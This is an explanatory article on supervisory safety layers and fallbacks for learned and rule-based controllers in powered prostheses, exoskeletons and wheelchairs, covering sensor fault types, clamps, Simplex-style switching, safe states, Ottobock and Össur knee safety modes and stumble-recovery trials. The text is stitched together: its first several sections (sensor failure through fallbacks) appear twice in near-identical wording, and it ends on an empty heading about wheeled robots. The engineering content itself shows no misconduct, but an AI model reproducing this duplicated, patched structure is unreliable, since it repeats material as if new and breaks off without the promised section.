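# Fallback and supervisory safety layers for learned controllers in assistive robots and prostheses

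## What a safety layer does when a sensor fails

In powered prostheses, exoskeletons and robotic wheelchairs, sensors take measurements, a controller chooses a command, and a motor carries it out on or beside a human body. This loop repeats every few milliseconds. In many research devices the controller is learned, meaning that engineers fitted its behaviour to data or had it learn by trial and error instead of writing rules. Nobody can read such a controller line by line and confirm that it is harmless, so designers often add a supervisor, a separate layer that checks the signals going in or the commands coming out and can limit, replace or stop the controller.

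Suppose one channel of the load sensor in a prosthetic leg drops to zero mid-step, while a person with an above-knee amputation has their full weight on the foot. The controller still has to choose its next command ten milliseconds later. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Towards Unified, Tuning-Free Assistance* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) suggests what could follow. It describes a powered knee and ankle controlled by a neural network that reads 28 sensor channels and, while the foot is on the ground, directly sets the torque at both joints. To find out which sensors the network relied on, the researchers set the channel for the front-to-back bending moment to zero in recorded walking data, and the predicted peak ankle torque fell by 76%. This offline test is a small example of fault injection, in which engineers introduce a fault on purpose to see how the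 system responds.

The same load cell also measures the force along the leg, which the controller uses to track whether the gait phase is stance (foot bearing weight) or swing (foot in the air). When the force falls below 25% of body weight, the controller switches from torque control to the position control it uses for swing. If the sensor failed and read zero in mid-stance, the leg would begin a swing movement while the user was standing on it. Shim and colleagues point out that a false switch lasts a single sample and corrects itself at the next threshold crossing. This holds for a brief glitch, but a load cell that stays at zero never crosses the threshold again.

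### What the learned part decides

The most ambitious learned controllers in these devices set joint torques directly from raw signals, but often the learned controller has a narrower job. In some experimental legs, a classifier uses electromyography (EMG), the electrical activity of muscles, recorded by up to nine electrodes on the thigh, to infer whether the user is about to climb a stair or continue on level ground. A conventional controller then moves the joints accordingly. Fleming, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, call this "supervisory" control, but the term does not refer to a safety supervisor.

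In other systems, the network estimates gait phase. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues, 2025) describes an exoskeleton that estimates phase from motion sensors and ankle encoders, then converts it into a torque using a preset curve. *IMU-based Real-Time Crutch Gait Phase and Step Detections in Lower-Limb Exoskeletons* (Shakkour, Hexner and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses only one motion sensor, in the handle of a crutch, and detects 94% of crutch steps.

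When Fleming and colleagues reviewed commercial powered legs, the devices ran on finite-state machines, which step through a fixed list of states such as stance and swing, and none took commands from EMG. Much of the best-documented safety engineering in this field was therefore built for conventional controllers. Its results apply to learned controllers only to the extent that the safety layer does not depend on the type of controller it supervises.

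Tourk and colleagues point out that if a sensor drops out, a learned controller still makes a prediction and the exoskeleton still acts on it. The size of the error depends partly on how many other signals remain. The knee exoskeleton in *Design and Validation of a Robotic Knee Exoskeleton* (2026) estimates knee torque from three signals (two rotation speeds and the knee angle). Its designers added noise and offsets to these signals during training, which prepares the network better for inaccurate readings than for missing ones.

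### How sensors fail

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, separates faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but sending wrong data. The distinction applies equally well to a prosthesis, although the controller can still receive a number when a sensor has shut down.

| Fault | What the controller receives | Simple check | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
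| Dropout | Missing samples, zeros, or the last value repeated | No new data before a time limit | Zero can be a true reading, as on a load cell during swing |
| Frozen value | The same number for longer than expected | No variation over a set period | A joint at rest also gives a nearly constant reading |
| Noise | Large scatter around the true value | Variance above a limit | Healthy EMG looks noisy, and heel strike shakes every sensor |
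| Drift | An error that grows slowly | Comparison with another sensor or a model | Each single reading is smooth and within range |
| Saturation | A flat reading at the end of the sensor's range | Reading equal to the known limit | A hard step can reach the limit for a moment |

A cable that delivers no data is easy to detect. Drift is hard to detect because nothing in the signal itself looks wrong. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* that a channel can stay biased, stick at its last valid reading or fall out of sync with the others and still look plausible.

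Feedback control can mask a sensor's error, as *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) notes for heating and ventilation systems. The same can happen in a motorized knee. If the angle sensor reads 5 degrees too low and the target is 10 degrees, the motor moves the joint until the sensor reads 10. The knee is then at 15 degrees, but the recorded signal matches the target.

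Good performance on clean data is weak evidence of how a controller will behave when a sensor fails. Windmann and colleagues tested forecasting models on four datasets (air quality, a wind turbine, an electrical transformer and road traffic) with eight artificial faults. Models with low error on clean data could degrade sharply under faults, and the ranking of the models could change. None of the data came from a human leg, but the results are a reason to distrust an accuracy figure for a prosthesis that was measured only with working sensors.

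A detector has to wait to see whether a reading changes before it can call the reading frozen. Shim and colleagues cite a swing phase of 520 to 570 milliseconds for people walking on passive above-knee prostheses, so a 200-millisecond wait takes up more than a third of it. Waiting also lets an error last longer, which the user may notice. A university news release by Shipman (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers programmed a prosthetic leg to make errors. Longer errors and errors under load were more noticeable than short errors or errors with no weight on the leg, which people often missed.

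### Four places to act

A supervisor can correct the input signals and leave the learned controller running. Its fault detector checks whether each signal is still reliable and marks any bad channel, which the supervisor then ignores or replaces with an estimate from the other channels. This is the least intrusive intervention, but it depends on the detector being right.

The safety layer can also act on the output command. The simplest version is a clamp, such as max(−1, min(1, *u*)), an example from *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021). It leaves a command *u* between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets anything outside that range to the nearer limit. A more refined filter searches for the command closest to the requested one that still keeps the system within its safety constraints. Shakkour and colleagues put a finite-state machine after their network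 for a related reason, to keep the sequence of gait phases physically sensible.

Clamps are easy to implement and useful, but one would not have helped in the opening example. The dead channel caused the network to command too little ankle torque, and 24% of a normal push is well below any sensible ceiling. A clamp also would not prevent a torque of ordinary size at the wrong moment of the step.

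A more drastic measure is to replace the controller altogether with a fallback, a simpler behaviour that takes over when the supervisor stops relying on the normal controller. The classic form is the Simplex architecture, in which a monitor makes the switch before recovery becomes impossible. Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a layer needs no information about the inner structure of the controller it monitors, which may even be a person. One of their examples is an F-16 system that, in May 2016, pulled the aircraft out of a dive after its student pilot had passed out.

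The last place a safety layer can act is the power supply or the mechanics, where it can cut the current to the motor, apply a brake, or let a passive damper take the load. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in line with regulation, lists the three stop categories of the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 removes power at once, Category 1 slows the machine down first and then removes power, and Category 2 stops it under control and leaves the power on. Acting on the power has the major advantage of not requiring working software, but whether it helps the user depends on what the device does without power.

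### Fallbacks, and states that are safe to stay in

A safe state is a condition the device can hold without harming the user. A wheelchair has an obvious one. At rest on level ground it needs no sensor, no computer and no current to stay where it is, so for most faults the right fallback is to brake to a halt. (A level crossing would be an exception.)

A leg in mid-step may have no such state. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) explain that standard machine safety treats the unpowered state as the safe one, but a two-legged walking robot falls over without power. Its safe state is a balanced stand, which the controller must actively maintain. If the stop command arrives while the robot is on one foot, it generally cannot freeze and must finish the current step before it can stand still.

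A powered prosthesis that shuts down can cause a fall, even though its user, unlike a humanoid, has another leg and a working sense of balance. A notice from the manufacturer Össur, *Power Knee Battery Connection Issues*, warns that a momentary loss of power in its motorised knee can remove support and lead to a fall, and that a knock to the heel or toe of the prosthesis may disturb the battery connection. The US regulator, the FDA, lists a recall of an Össur prosthetic knee in which firmware faults could shut the device down and cause falls.

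Switching off is a much better fallback for some worn devices. Tourk and colleagues chose it for their ankle exoskeleton, which stops assisting when the sensor data look unlike the training data, leaving the wearer to walk unaided. The wrong torque while the foot is in the air could trip this wearer, so no torque is less harmful. The same fallback is less suitable for an exoskeleton that holds up a person who cannot stand, because switching it off could let them fall.

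Sometimes a device must act before it can stop safely. The EU AI Act requires that a stop procedure let a system "come to a halt in a safe state". In *ARC-2*'s example, a robot that is moving a patient should return the patient to a supported position before its controller gives up any more authority.

Designers often arrange several fallbacks in order. The scheme in *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) first tries a safe stop, then a short reverse movement to the last acceptable state, then a new plan, then a call for a human operator. It can treat the safe stop as always available only because it assumes engineers have already verified the braking manoeuvre for every state in the robot's operating range. That verification is most of the difficulty for a humanoid, and probably for a prosthetic knee.

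## What a safety layer does when a sensor fails

In powered prostheses, exoskeletons and robotic wheelchairs, sensors take measurements, a controller chooses a command, and a motor carries it out on or beside a human body. This loop repeats every few milliseconds. In many research devices the controller is learned, which means that engineers fitted its behaviour to data, or let it find that behaviour by trial and error, instead of writing rules for it. Nobody can confirm that such a controller is harmless by reading it line by line, so designers often add a supervisor, a separate layer that checks the controller's input signals or output commands and can limit, replace or stop the controller.

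Suppose a person with an above-knee amputation is mid-step, with their full weight on the prosthetic foot, when one channel of the leg's load sensor drops to zero. The controller has to choose its next command ten milliseconds later. *End-to-End Control of a Powered Knee-Ankle Prosthesis Towards Unified, Tuning-Free Assistance* (Shim, Nuesslein and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of what could happen next. It describes a powered knee and ankle controlled by a neural network that reads 28 sensor channels and, while the foot is on the ground, sets the torque at both joints directly. To find out which sensors the network relied on, the researchers set the channel for the front-to-back bending moment to zero in recorded walking data. The predicted peak ankle torque fell by 76%. This offline test is a small example of fault injection, in which engineers introduce a fault on purpose to see how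 the system responds.

The same load cell also measures the force along the leg, which the controller uses to track gait phase: stance when the foot bears weight, swing when it is in the air. When the force falls below 25% of body weight, the controller changes from torque control to the position control it uses for swing. If the force reading failed to zero in mid-stance, the leg would begin a swing movement with the user standing on it. The controller would not switch back, because a reading that stays at zero never crosses the threshold again. Shim and colleagues point out that a false switch lasts a single sample and corrects itself at the next threshold crossing, but this applies only to brief glitches.

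### What the learned part decides

The most ambitious job for a learned controller in these devices is to set joint torques directly from raw signals, but its job is often narrower. In some experimental legs, as many as nine electrodes on the thigh record the electrical activity of muscles, a technique called electromyography (EMG). A classifier uses these signals to infer whether the user is about to climb a stair or continue on the flat, and a conventional controller then moves the joints accordingly. Fleming, Stafford and colleagues (2021), in *Myoelectric control of robotic lower limb prostheses*, call this arrangement "supervisory" control, but they don't mean a safety supervisor.

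In other devices, the network estimates gait phase. *Uncertainty-Aware Ankle Exoskeleton Control* (Tourk, Galoaa and colleagues, 2025) describes an exoskeleton that estimates phase from motion sensors and ankle encoders, then uses a curve to convert the phase into a torque. The system in *IMU-based Real-Time Crutch Gait Phase and Step Detections in Lower-Limb Exoskeletons* (Shakkour, Hexner and colleagues, 2026) uses only one motion sensor, in the handle of a crutch, and detects 94% of crutch steps.

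When Fleming and colleagues reviewed commercial powered legs, the legs ran on finite-state machines, which step through a fixed list of states such as stance and swing, and none took commands from EMG. Much of the best-documented safety engineering in this field was therefore built on top of conventional controllers. Its results transfer to learned controllers only to the extent that the safety layer does not depend on the controller beneath it.

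When a sensor drops out, a learned controller still makes a prediction and the exoskeleton still acts on it, as Tourk and colleagues point out. How bad the prediction gets depends partly on how many other signals remain. The knee exoskeleton in *Design and Validation of a Robotic Knee Exoskeleton* (2026) estimates knee torque from three signals (two rotation speeds and the knee angle). Its designers added noise and offsets to these signals in training, which prepares the network better for an inaccurate sensor than for a missing one.

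### How sensors fail

*Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home sensors, distinguishes faults that shut a sensor down from faults that leave it running but sending wrong data. The distinction also applies to a prosthesis, although the controller can receive a normal-looking number from a sensor that has shut down.

| Fault | What the controller receives | Simple check | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
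| Dropout | Missing samples, zeros, or the last value repeated | No new data before a time limit | Zero can be a true reading, as on a load cell during swing |
| Frozen value | The same number for longer than expected | No variation over a set period | A joint at rest also gives a nearly constant reading |
| Noise | Large scatter around the true value | Variance above a limit | Healthy EMG looks noisy, and heel strike shakes the sensors |
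| Drift | An error that grows slowly | Comparison with another sensor or a model | Each single reading is smooth and within range |
| Saturation | A flat reading at the end of the sensor's range | Reading equal to the known limit | A hard step can reach the limit for a moment |

A cable that delivers no data is easy to detect, but drift is hard to detect because nothing in the signal itself looks wrong. Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* that a channel can look plausible even when it is persistently biased, stuck at its last valid reading or out of sync with the others.

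A feedback control loop can mask a sensor's error. *Ground-Truth-Aware Stress Testing of a Closed-Loop Smart-Building Digital Twin Under Sensor Drift* (2026) notes this for heating and ventilation systems, and the same could happen in a motorized knee. If the angle sensor reads 5 degrees too low and the target is 10 degrees, the motor moves the joint until the sensor reads 10. The knee is then at 15 degrees, but the recorded signal matches the target.

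Good performance on clean data is weak evidence of how a system will behave when a sensor fails. Windmann and colleagues tested forecasting models on four datasets (air quality, a wind turbine, an electrical transformer and road traffic) with eight artificial faults. Models with low error on clean data could degrade sharply, and the models could rank differently under faults. None of the data came from a human leg, but the results are a reason to distrust a prosthesis's accuracy figure if it was measured without sensor faults.

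Detecting a frozen sensor takes time because the detector has to wait to see whether the reading changes. Shim and colleagues cite a swing phase of 520 to 570 milliseconds for people walking on passive above-knee prostheses, so a detector that waits 200 milliseconds uses more than a third of that phase. A university news release by Shipman (2014) describes an experiment in which researchers programmed a prosthetic leg to make errors. Users did not notice some of them, particularly short errors and those that occurred with no weight on the leg.

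### Four places to act

A supervisor can act on the input signals. Its fault detector checks whether each signal is still reliable and flags bad channels. The supervisor then ignores a flagged channel or replaces its signal with an estimate from the other channels, and the learned controller keeps running on the cleaner data. This is the least intrusive intervention, and it depends on the detector being right.

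The safety layer can also act on the output command. The simplest version is a clamp, such as max(−1, min(1, *u*)), an example given by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. It leaves a command *u* between −1 and 1 unchanged and sets anything outside that range to the nearer limit. A more refined filter searches for the command closest to the requested one that still keeps the system within its safety constraints. Similarly, Shakkour and colleagues put a finite-state machine after their network to keep the sequence of gait phases physically sensible.

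Clamps are useful and easy to add, but a ceiling on torque would not have helped the walker with the dead load-cell channel. The network commanded too little ankle torque, 24% of a normal push, which is well inside any sensible limit. A ceiling would also miss a torque of ordinary size applied at the wrong moment of the step.

A more drastic measure is for the supervisor to replace the normal controller with a fallback, a simpler behaviour used when the normal controller is no longer considered trustworthy. In the Simplex architecture, the classic form of this approach, a monitor makes the switch before recovery becomes impossible. Hobbs and colleagues stress that such a layer requires no information about the inner structure of the controller, which may even be a person. One of their examples is a system on the F-16 fighter that pulled an aircraft out of a dive in May 2016 after its student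 pilot had passed out.

The last place a safety layer can act is the power supply or the mechanics, where it can cut the current to the motor, apply a brake, or let a passive damper take the load. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems in line with regulation, lists the three stop categories of the machinery standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 removes power immediately, Category 1 slows the machine down before removing power, and Category 2 stops it under control and leaves the power on. Cutting the power can work even when the control software does not, but whether it helps the user depends on what the device does without power.

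### Fallbacks, and states that are safe to stay in

A safe state is a condition the device can hold without harming the user. A wheelchair has an obvious one. At rest on level ground it needs no sensor, no computer and no current to stay where it is, so for most faults the right fallback is to brake to a halt. (The middle of a road would be an exception.)

A leg in mid-step may have no safe state in which to stop. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard machine safety treats the unpowered state as safe, but a walking two-legged robot falls over without power. Its safe state is a balanced stand, which the controller has to maintain actively. If the stop command arrives while the robot is on one foot, the robot generally cannot freeze in place and must finish the step before it can stand still.

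A person can fall when a powered prosthesis fails, even though they have another leg and a sense of balance, unlike a humanoid. Össur's notice *Power Knee Battery Connection Issues* warns that a momentary loss of power in its motorised knee can take away support and lead to a fall, and that an impact to the heel or toe of the prosthesis may be enough to disrupt the battery connection. The US Food and Drug Administration lists a recall of an Össur prosthetic knee in which firmware faults could shut the device down and cause falls.

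Switching off suits some worn devices much better. Tourk and colleagues chose it as the fallback for their ankle exoskeleton. When the sensor data look unlike the training data, the device stops assisting and the wearer walks unaided. A wrongly timed torque on a foot in the air could trip the wearer, so applying no torque is less harmful for that user.

Sometimes the device must complete an action before it can stop safely. The EU AI Act calls for a stop procedure that lets a system "come to a halt in a safe state". *ARC-2* gives the example of a robot moving a patient, which should return the patient to a supported position before it gives up any more authority.

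Designers may therefore arrange several fallbacks in order. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) uses a safe stop, then a short reverse movement to the last acceptable state, then a new plan, then a call for a human operator. It treats the safe stop as always available because it assumes that engineers have verified the braking manoeuvre in advance for every state in the robot's operating range. For a walking robot, that verification is most of the problem. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) therefore examines which states still allow a given stopping behaviour to work. Those states make up the recoverable set, and the supervisor has to trigger the stop before the robot leaves it.

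A fallback can also fail together with the controller it replaces. If both read the same load cell or run on the same battery, one fault disables both, which engineers call a common-cause failure. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends fallbacks that do not rely on the failed components, but this is hard to do on a leg with only one load cell. Shared faults also reduce the benefit of redundancy. For a pair of redundant channels, Ding and colleagues use a cautious common-cause factor of 10%, meaning that one dangerous failure in ten disables both. If each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing in a year, this factor makes the chance of losing both about 1 in 100,000, compared with 1 in 100 million if the failures were independent.

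### What backs a claim of safety

The strongest support for a safety layer is a theorem, which Hobbs and colleagues set out in its usual form. If the system starts inside a certain set of states, the layer keeps it there for all time, whatever the main controller commands, even if that controller is a neural network. But the theorem is about a mathematical model, and Hobbs and colleagues say the guarantee is invalid when the real system departs far enough from that model. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, likewise hold that a verified property gives practical assurance only once somebody connects it to the requirements of the whole system. Sensor failure undermines a more basic assumption, because the layer computes its output from the device's state, which it gets from sensors. Unless the designer has allowed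 for the measurement error, a proof of safety may offer little assurance when a load cell fails.

Other layers have failure rates measured in trials. Tourk and colleagues tested theirs outdoors on three new users and report an F1 score of 89.3 out of 100, which accounts for both missed detections and false alarms. The test was about unfamiliar movements, so the score does not apply to sensor failures. Ding and colleagues cut the communication link to their humanoid in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced stand every time. With only twelve trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22% at 95% confidence. The number of failures also depends on how much a device is used. Shim and colleagues calculate that a classifier with 99% accuracy makes 30 to 40 mistakes a day for someone who takes 3,000 to 4,000 steps on a prosthesis. A low accident rate can also come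 from a device that hardly ever moves, so *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* recommends reporting the frequency of fallbacks alongside the collision rate.

Many protections are design rules that an engineer judged would help, with no theorem or rate to support them. Shim and colleagues add two such terms to the torque that their network outputs. One resists fast bending of the knee, up to a cap tied to body weight, so that the knee does not buckle. The other slows the joint near the end of its range. Participants could walk without these terms, and the researchers adjusted them to each user's preference and comfort. These sensible precautions may well prevent falls, but the paper gives no figure for how many. Both terms depend on the speed of the joint, so they need a working joint sensor.

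## Commercial prosthetic knees: the built-in safety mode

A microprocessor knee is a prosthetic knee with a small computer that adjusts how strongly the joint resists bending and straightening. Most of these knees have no motor, so the user swings the leg from the hip. In many models, a hydraulic unit slows the knee by forcing oil through valves. The knee must resist bending while the foot is on the ground so that it does not fold under the user's weight, but it must bend easily while the foot is in the air so that the toe clears the ground. The wrong resistance at either time can cause a fall.

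The control that manufacturers document for these knees is rule-based. The knees therefore show what a fallback looks like in everyday use, but not how well it would work with a learned controller.

### Rules for stance and swing

The German company Ottobock makes the Kenevo knee for people who walk indoors or, with restrictions, outdoors, at no more than 3 km/h. According to Ottobock's *Kenevo 3C60* (2025), the instructions for the professionals who fit it, the knee updates and evaluates its sensor data 100 times per second, or about fifty times during a half-second swing. The *genium x4 microprocessor manual* gives the same rate for another Ottobock knee.

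The Kenevo lowers its resistance for a swing phase only when the knee is straight, the load on the leg is falling towards the end of stance, and the lower leg is both tilted forward and rotating forward. To let the user sit down, the knee also eases its resistance when the lower leg tilts backward while the prosthesis carries 15% to 70% of body weight. The prosthetist can instead select a locked mode, meant for people who walk only indoors.

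Because all four conditions must hold, one bad reading is often not enough to release the knee. If the load reading falsely drops to zero while the user is standing upright on the leg, the knee should stay stiff because the lower leg is not tilting forward. In the research leg of Shim and colleagues, by contrast, a low force reading was enough to start a swing. The protection is weaker late in the step, when the knee is straight and the lower leg is tilting and rotating forward, because a false load reading could then meet the one remaining condition.

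### What the Kenevo does after a fault

The Kenevo switches to safety mode when it detects a critical fault, such as the loss of a sensor signal. Ottobock also lists a failed valve drive and a disconnected tube adapter as critical faults. The adapter joins the knee to the foot and has a cable running through it. If a technician damages this cable while cutting the tube to length, the knee can enter safety mode later.

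Safety mode sets a high resistance to bending and a low resistance to straightening. If the knee is bent when the fault occurs, the user can still straighten it, and once straight it resists bending. The user can walk to a limited extent, but probably has to bring the leg forward with little knee bend, for example by swinging it out to the side. Someone who already uses the locked mode may notice little difference on level ground.

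Just before it switches to safety mode, the knee beeps and vibrates. The signal for a severe error is thirty long beeps, together with one long and one short vibration repeated every three seconds. To try to clear the error, the user connects the battery charger for at least five seconds, then disconnects it. Ottobock forbids wearing the prosthesis while it charges, so the user must take it off first. If safety mode comes back, the fault is permanent and the user must stop using the knee until a service centre has inspected it.

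When the battery runs out, the Kenevo sets the same two resistances and then switches off. It can do this because a hydraulic damper needs no power to resist movement under the user's weight. This is a major advantage over a motorized knee such as Össur's Power Knee.

Some of the Kenevo's fallbacks are abrupt, but its response to overheating is gradual. If the hydraulic unit gets too hot, for instance on a long downhill walk, the resistance to bending rises with the temperature and returns to normal as the unit cools. The user feels a long vibration every five seconds and has time to slow down.

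Ottobock warns in its table of error signals that after a severe error there is "possibly no switching into safety mode". Water inside the knee or mechanical damage can prevent the switch. A continuous vibration signals total failure. The electronics then no longer control the knee, and either safety mode is active or the valve is in an "undetermined" state. Ottobock describes the knee's resulting behaviour as unknown.

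The valve is a possible source of common-cause failure because normal control and safety mode both work by changing the resistance of the same hydraulic unit. If the valve jams open during swing, the computer may detect the fault and still have no way to stiffen the knee.

The warning signals can also fail. Ottobock requires that users be able to perceive visual or acoustic signals or vibrations, so the safety system depends partly on the user noticing them. After its self-test, the knee can give a maintenance signal of three short beeps. In that condition it may no longer vibrate, although Ottobock still allows unrestricted use, and a user who is hard of hearing could then miss the warning.

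Ottobock warns that even a successful switch can cause a fall, because the resistance changes suddenly. The instructions are good evidence of how the engineers designed the fallback, since they describe the intended behaviour and its known exceptions. They don't give a rate for either, so they are weak evidence of how many falls the fallback prevents.

The same fallback could support a learned controller. If engineers replaced the four swing conditions with a neural network, safety mode could still respond when a sensor stopped sending data, but it would not respond when the network produced the wrong output from valid signals. To guard against such errors, they would need to keep the old conditions as a separate check on the network's output.

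### Graded faults, and a brace that blocks the swing

A single safety mode treats a minor fault like a serious one. Ottobock grades the response more finely in some of its other knees.

| Device and fault | Resistance to bending | Swing phase |
|---|---|---|
| Kenevo, critical fault such as a lost sensor signal | High | Limited walking |
| Genium X3, moderate error | Constant, at the stance level | Can still start |
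| Genium X3, critical error such as a failed valve drive | High | Blocked |
| C-Brace, critical fault such as a lost sensor signal | The value set for stance | Blocked |

After a moderate error, the Genium X3 can still start a swing, but whether it can control that swing depends on what has failed. According to Ottobock, a critical error leaves the knee with high stance resistance and no further swing phase. Ottobock's *Important Patient Information* for the related Genium similarly distinguishes sensor failures, after which the user can still walk with restrictions, from valve faults, which leave the knee stiff and prevent a swing phase.

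The prosthetist can also set in advance whether the Genium X3's safety mode gives high or low resistance to bending. A low setting presumably suits someone strong enough to keep the knee straight with their hip muscles. Choosing the setting at the fitting appointment lets the prosthetist account for the user's strength and habits, but not for what the user will be doing when a fault happens.

Changes in resistance matter on stairs because the user descends by letting the knee bend slowly under their weight, and a change halfway down alters the movement they are relying on. For the Genium X3, Ottobock tells users to stop at once if the alarm sounds on the stairs and to check whether stance control is still active, so the user has to find out what the fallback has done before putting weight on the knee.

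The C-Brace is a leg brace with a controlled knee joint. In safety mode it applies the resistance set for stance and does not trigger a swing phase, which Ottobock says keeps the user safe even though the brace is not active. Holding a button for five seconds silences the alarm but leaves the brace in safety mode. Holding it for another five seconds starts a check of the sensor, and if there is a signal, for example because a loose contact has been restored, the brace returns to normal operation. This is a sensible check for a bad connection, but a drifting sensor could pass it because it also gives a signal.

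### Default stance and default swing

Every microprocessor knee needs a default resistance for when the sensor readings do not clearly justify changing it. Ottobock's C-Leg 4 stays stiff by default and releases for a swing only when several conditions hold, including forward tilt and forward movement of the leg. Össur's Rheo Knee XC instead defaults to low resistance and stiffens as load comes onto the leg.

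The C-Leg and Rheo Knee also differ mechanically. The C-Leg has two valves that separately control resistance to bending and straightening. The Rheo Knee has thin plates separated by oil containing tiny magnetic particles. A magnetic field makes the particles form chains between the plates, which increases resistance in both directions at once.

Researchers tested the two knees in a gait laboratory on six active people who had each lost one leg above the knee. The participants tried the knees in random order on separate days, with the same type of foot and the same alignment, after half a day to get used to them. Three of the researchers worked for Ottobock, and all six participants wore Ottobock knees in daily life, so the comparison may have favoured the C-Leg.

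The low-resistance default did better when participants took small steps. The Rheo Knee released for swing on every step, while the C-Leg released on only 89.9% of steps, and on 85.4% when the floor gave slightly under the foot. If a knee stays stiff when the user expects it to bend, the toe can catch on the ground.

The result reversed when the user walked backwards. The C-Leg supported the user on every step because the conditions for forward movement were not met. The Rheo Knee sometimes bent while the leg was moving back, then failed to stiffen when the foot landed. Some of these steps ended in falls, which the safety harness caught. In one trial the knee was bent about 32 degrees at landing and folded to about 100 degrees.

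The researchers also simulated trips by tugging a string attached to the prosthetic ankle while the knee was straightening during swing. Nobody fell with either prosthesis when the knee was bent less than 40 degrees as the foot landed. Above 40 degrees, 11 of 15 trials with the Rheo Knee ended in a fall, compared with 1 of 15 with the C-Leg.

The default explains only part of that difference. In these trials, both knees stiffened soon after the foot landed. But the C-Leg has a stumble function that resists bending more strongly than in normal stance, and its separate valves let the user straighten the leg at the same time. The Rheo Knee resisted straightening as well as bending. This supports the Kenevo's combination of high resistance to bending and low resistance to straightening, though the Kenevo's users are much less mobile than the six people tested in the laboratory.

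These tests show what can happen when working sensors do not give the readings that the rules require. None involved a broken sensor, but a dropout could have a similar effect. A knee that is stiff by default would most likely fail by missing a swing, which can trip a person who is walking. A knee that is loose by default would most likely fail by collapsing under load, which seems worse for someone with their full weight on the leg.

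### When stiffening is the wrong response

The best response to a stumble depends on when in the swing phase it happens, so a stiff knee is not always the right one. If an able-bodied person hits an obstacle early in swing, they usually bend the knee further and lift the foot over it. Late in swing, they usually extend the knee instead, putting the foot down and clearing the obstacle on the next step.

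*The prospective efficacy of stumble recovery responses in a powered knee prosthesis* (King, Eveld and colleagues, 2026) points out that knees such as the C-Leg can stiffen after a stumble. This helps prevent a collapse when the foot lands, but it effectively rules out lifting the foot over the obstacle. The user then has to reverse the leg's forward movement and get the foot down in time, which is hard early in swing.

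*A preliminary study of the efficacy of bimodal versus unimodal stumble recovery* (King, Eveld and colleagues, 2026) tested a motorized knee that could respond to a stumble by either lifting or lowering the leg. Its controller was rule-based. After detecting a stumble from the acceleration and rotation of the lower leg, it waited 20 milliseconds and checked how the impact had changed the angles of the lower leg and thigh. If the change was large enough and in the direction typical of a lifting response, the motor bent the knee further. Otherwise the controller chose lowering, the response more familiar to people who use knees without motors.

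Three people who use above-knee prostheses walked on a treadmill at 0.8 metres per second while researchers dropped 16-kilogram steel blocks in front of their feet. The participants wore headphones and goggles that blocked their view of the floor, and counted backwards by sevens so they could not prepare for the impact. A harness caught them and measured how much support they needed. The researchers counted a recovery as failed if the harness gave more than a small, fixed amount of support.

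The controller detected all 69 stumbles without a false alarm, but choosing the right response was harder. For stumbles early in swing, the first participant recovered every time, whether or not lifting was available. The second recovered from 50% with both responses available and from 75% with lowering only. The third recovered from 62.5% with both and from none with lowering only. Later in swing, both controllers mostly lowered the foot, and each participant's recovery rate was the same with either one.

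The knee's response can conflict with the user's. The second participant was born with a limb difference and had probably never used the lifting response on that side. Seven times she put the foot down after the knee had begun to lift it, and four of those attempts failed. The third participant did the same twice and failed both times. So the best response depends on the person as well as the gait phase.

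The study is too small to establish that having both responses prevents falls. In early swing, the only statistically significant difference was in the first participant's trunk angle. All three participants also completed the lowering-only tests first, so some of the improvement could have come from practice.

King and colleagues also compared the motorized knee with the same three people's own knees, two of which were C-Legs. The motorized knee never buckled, and in early swing all three participants kept their trunks more upright with it. But it did not reduce the rate of failed recoveries. Across all stumbles, the first participant recovered more often with the motorized knee (100% compared with 50%), while the third recovered less often (50% compared with 100%). The third had learned to turn sideways on his own C-Leg so that it could not fold, but didn't do this on the motorized knee.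 The percentages are rough because the participants' own knees were tested in far fewer trials, in some cases only three or four.

### Choosing a fallback without the sensor

In these experiments every sensor worked. A sensor fault would make it harder for the controller to choose the right response, because that choice depends on sensor readings. In the motorized knee, a single motion sensor on the lower leg detects the stumble and measures the shank angle. The controller calculates the thigh angle from the shank angle and the knee angle. If the motion sensor fails, the controller can no longer detect a stumble or determine the shank and thigh angles, the two it uses to choose a response.

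It could still fall back on lowering, but lowering is not always safe. The third participant never recovered with it early in swing. Straightening the knee under motor control also requires measuring the knee angle. The prototype has two sensors that can measure it, one on the motor and one on the joint, but it has no backup for the motion sensor.

The Kenevo largely avoids the problem because safety mode applies the same resistances in every gait phase, so the computer can set them without detecting whether the foot is on the ground. However, these resistances will sometimes be poorly suited to the phase in which the fault occurs. During stance, with the knee straight, the user probably needs extra resistance to bending. If the fault comes in mid-swing with the knee well bent, the user has to straighten the leg before it lands, much as in the trip tests. Low resistance to straightening helps,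 but only if the user reacts in time and has enough hip strength.

A supervisor could instead store the last gait phase it identified with confidence and use that to choose the fallback. This might work well for a sudden dropout, since at 100 evaluations per second the last good reading is only about 10 milliseconds old. The stored phase soon goes out of date, though, because the whole swing lasts about half a second. With drift, it may already be wrong by the time the detector flags a fault.

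## Wheeled robots: switching from a neural network to a simpler controller

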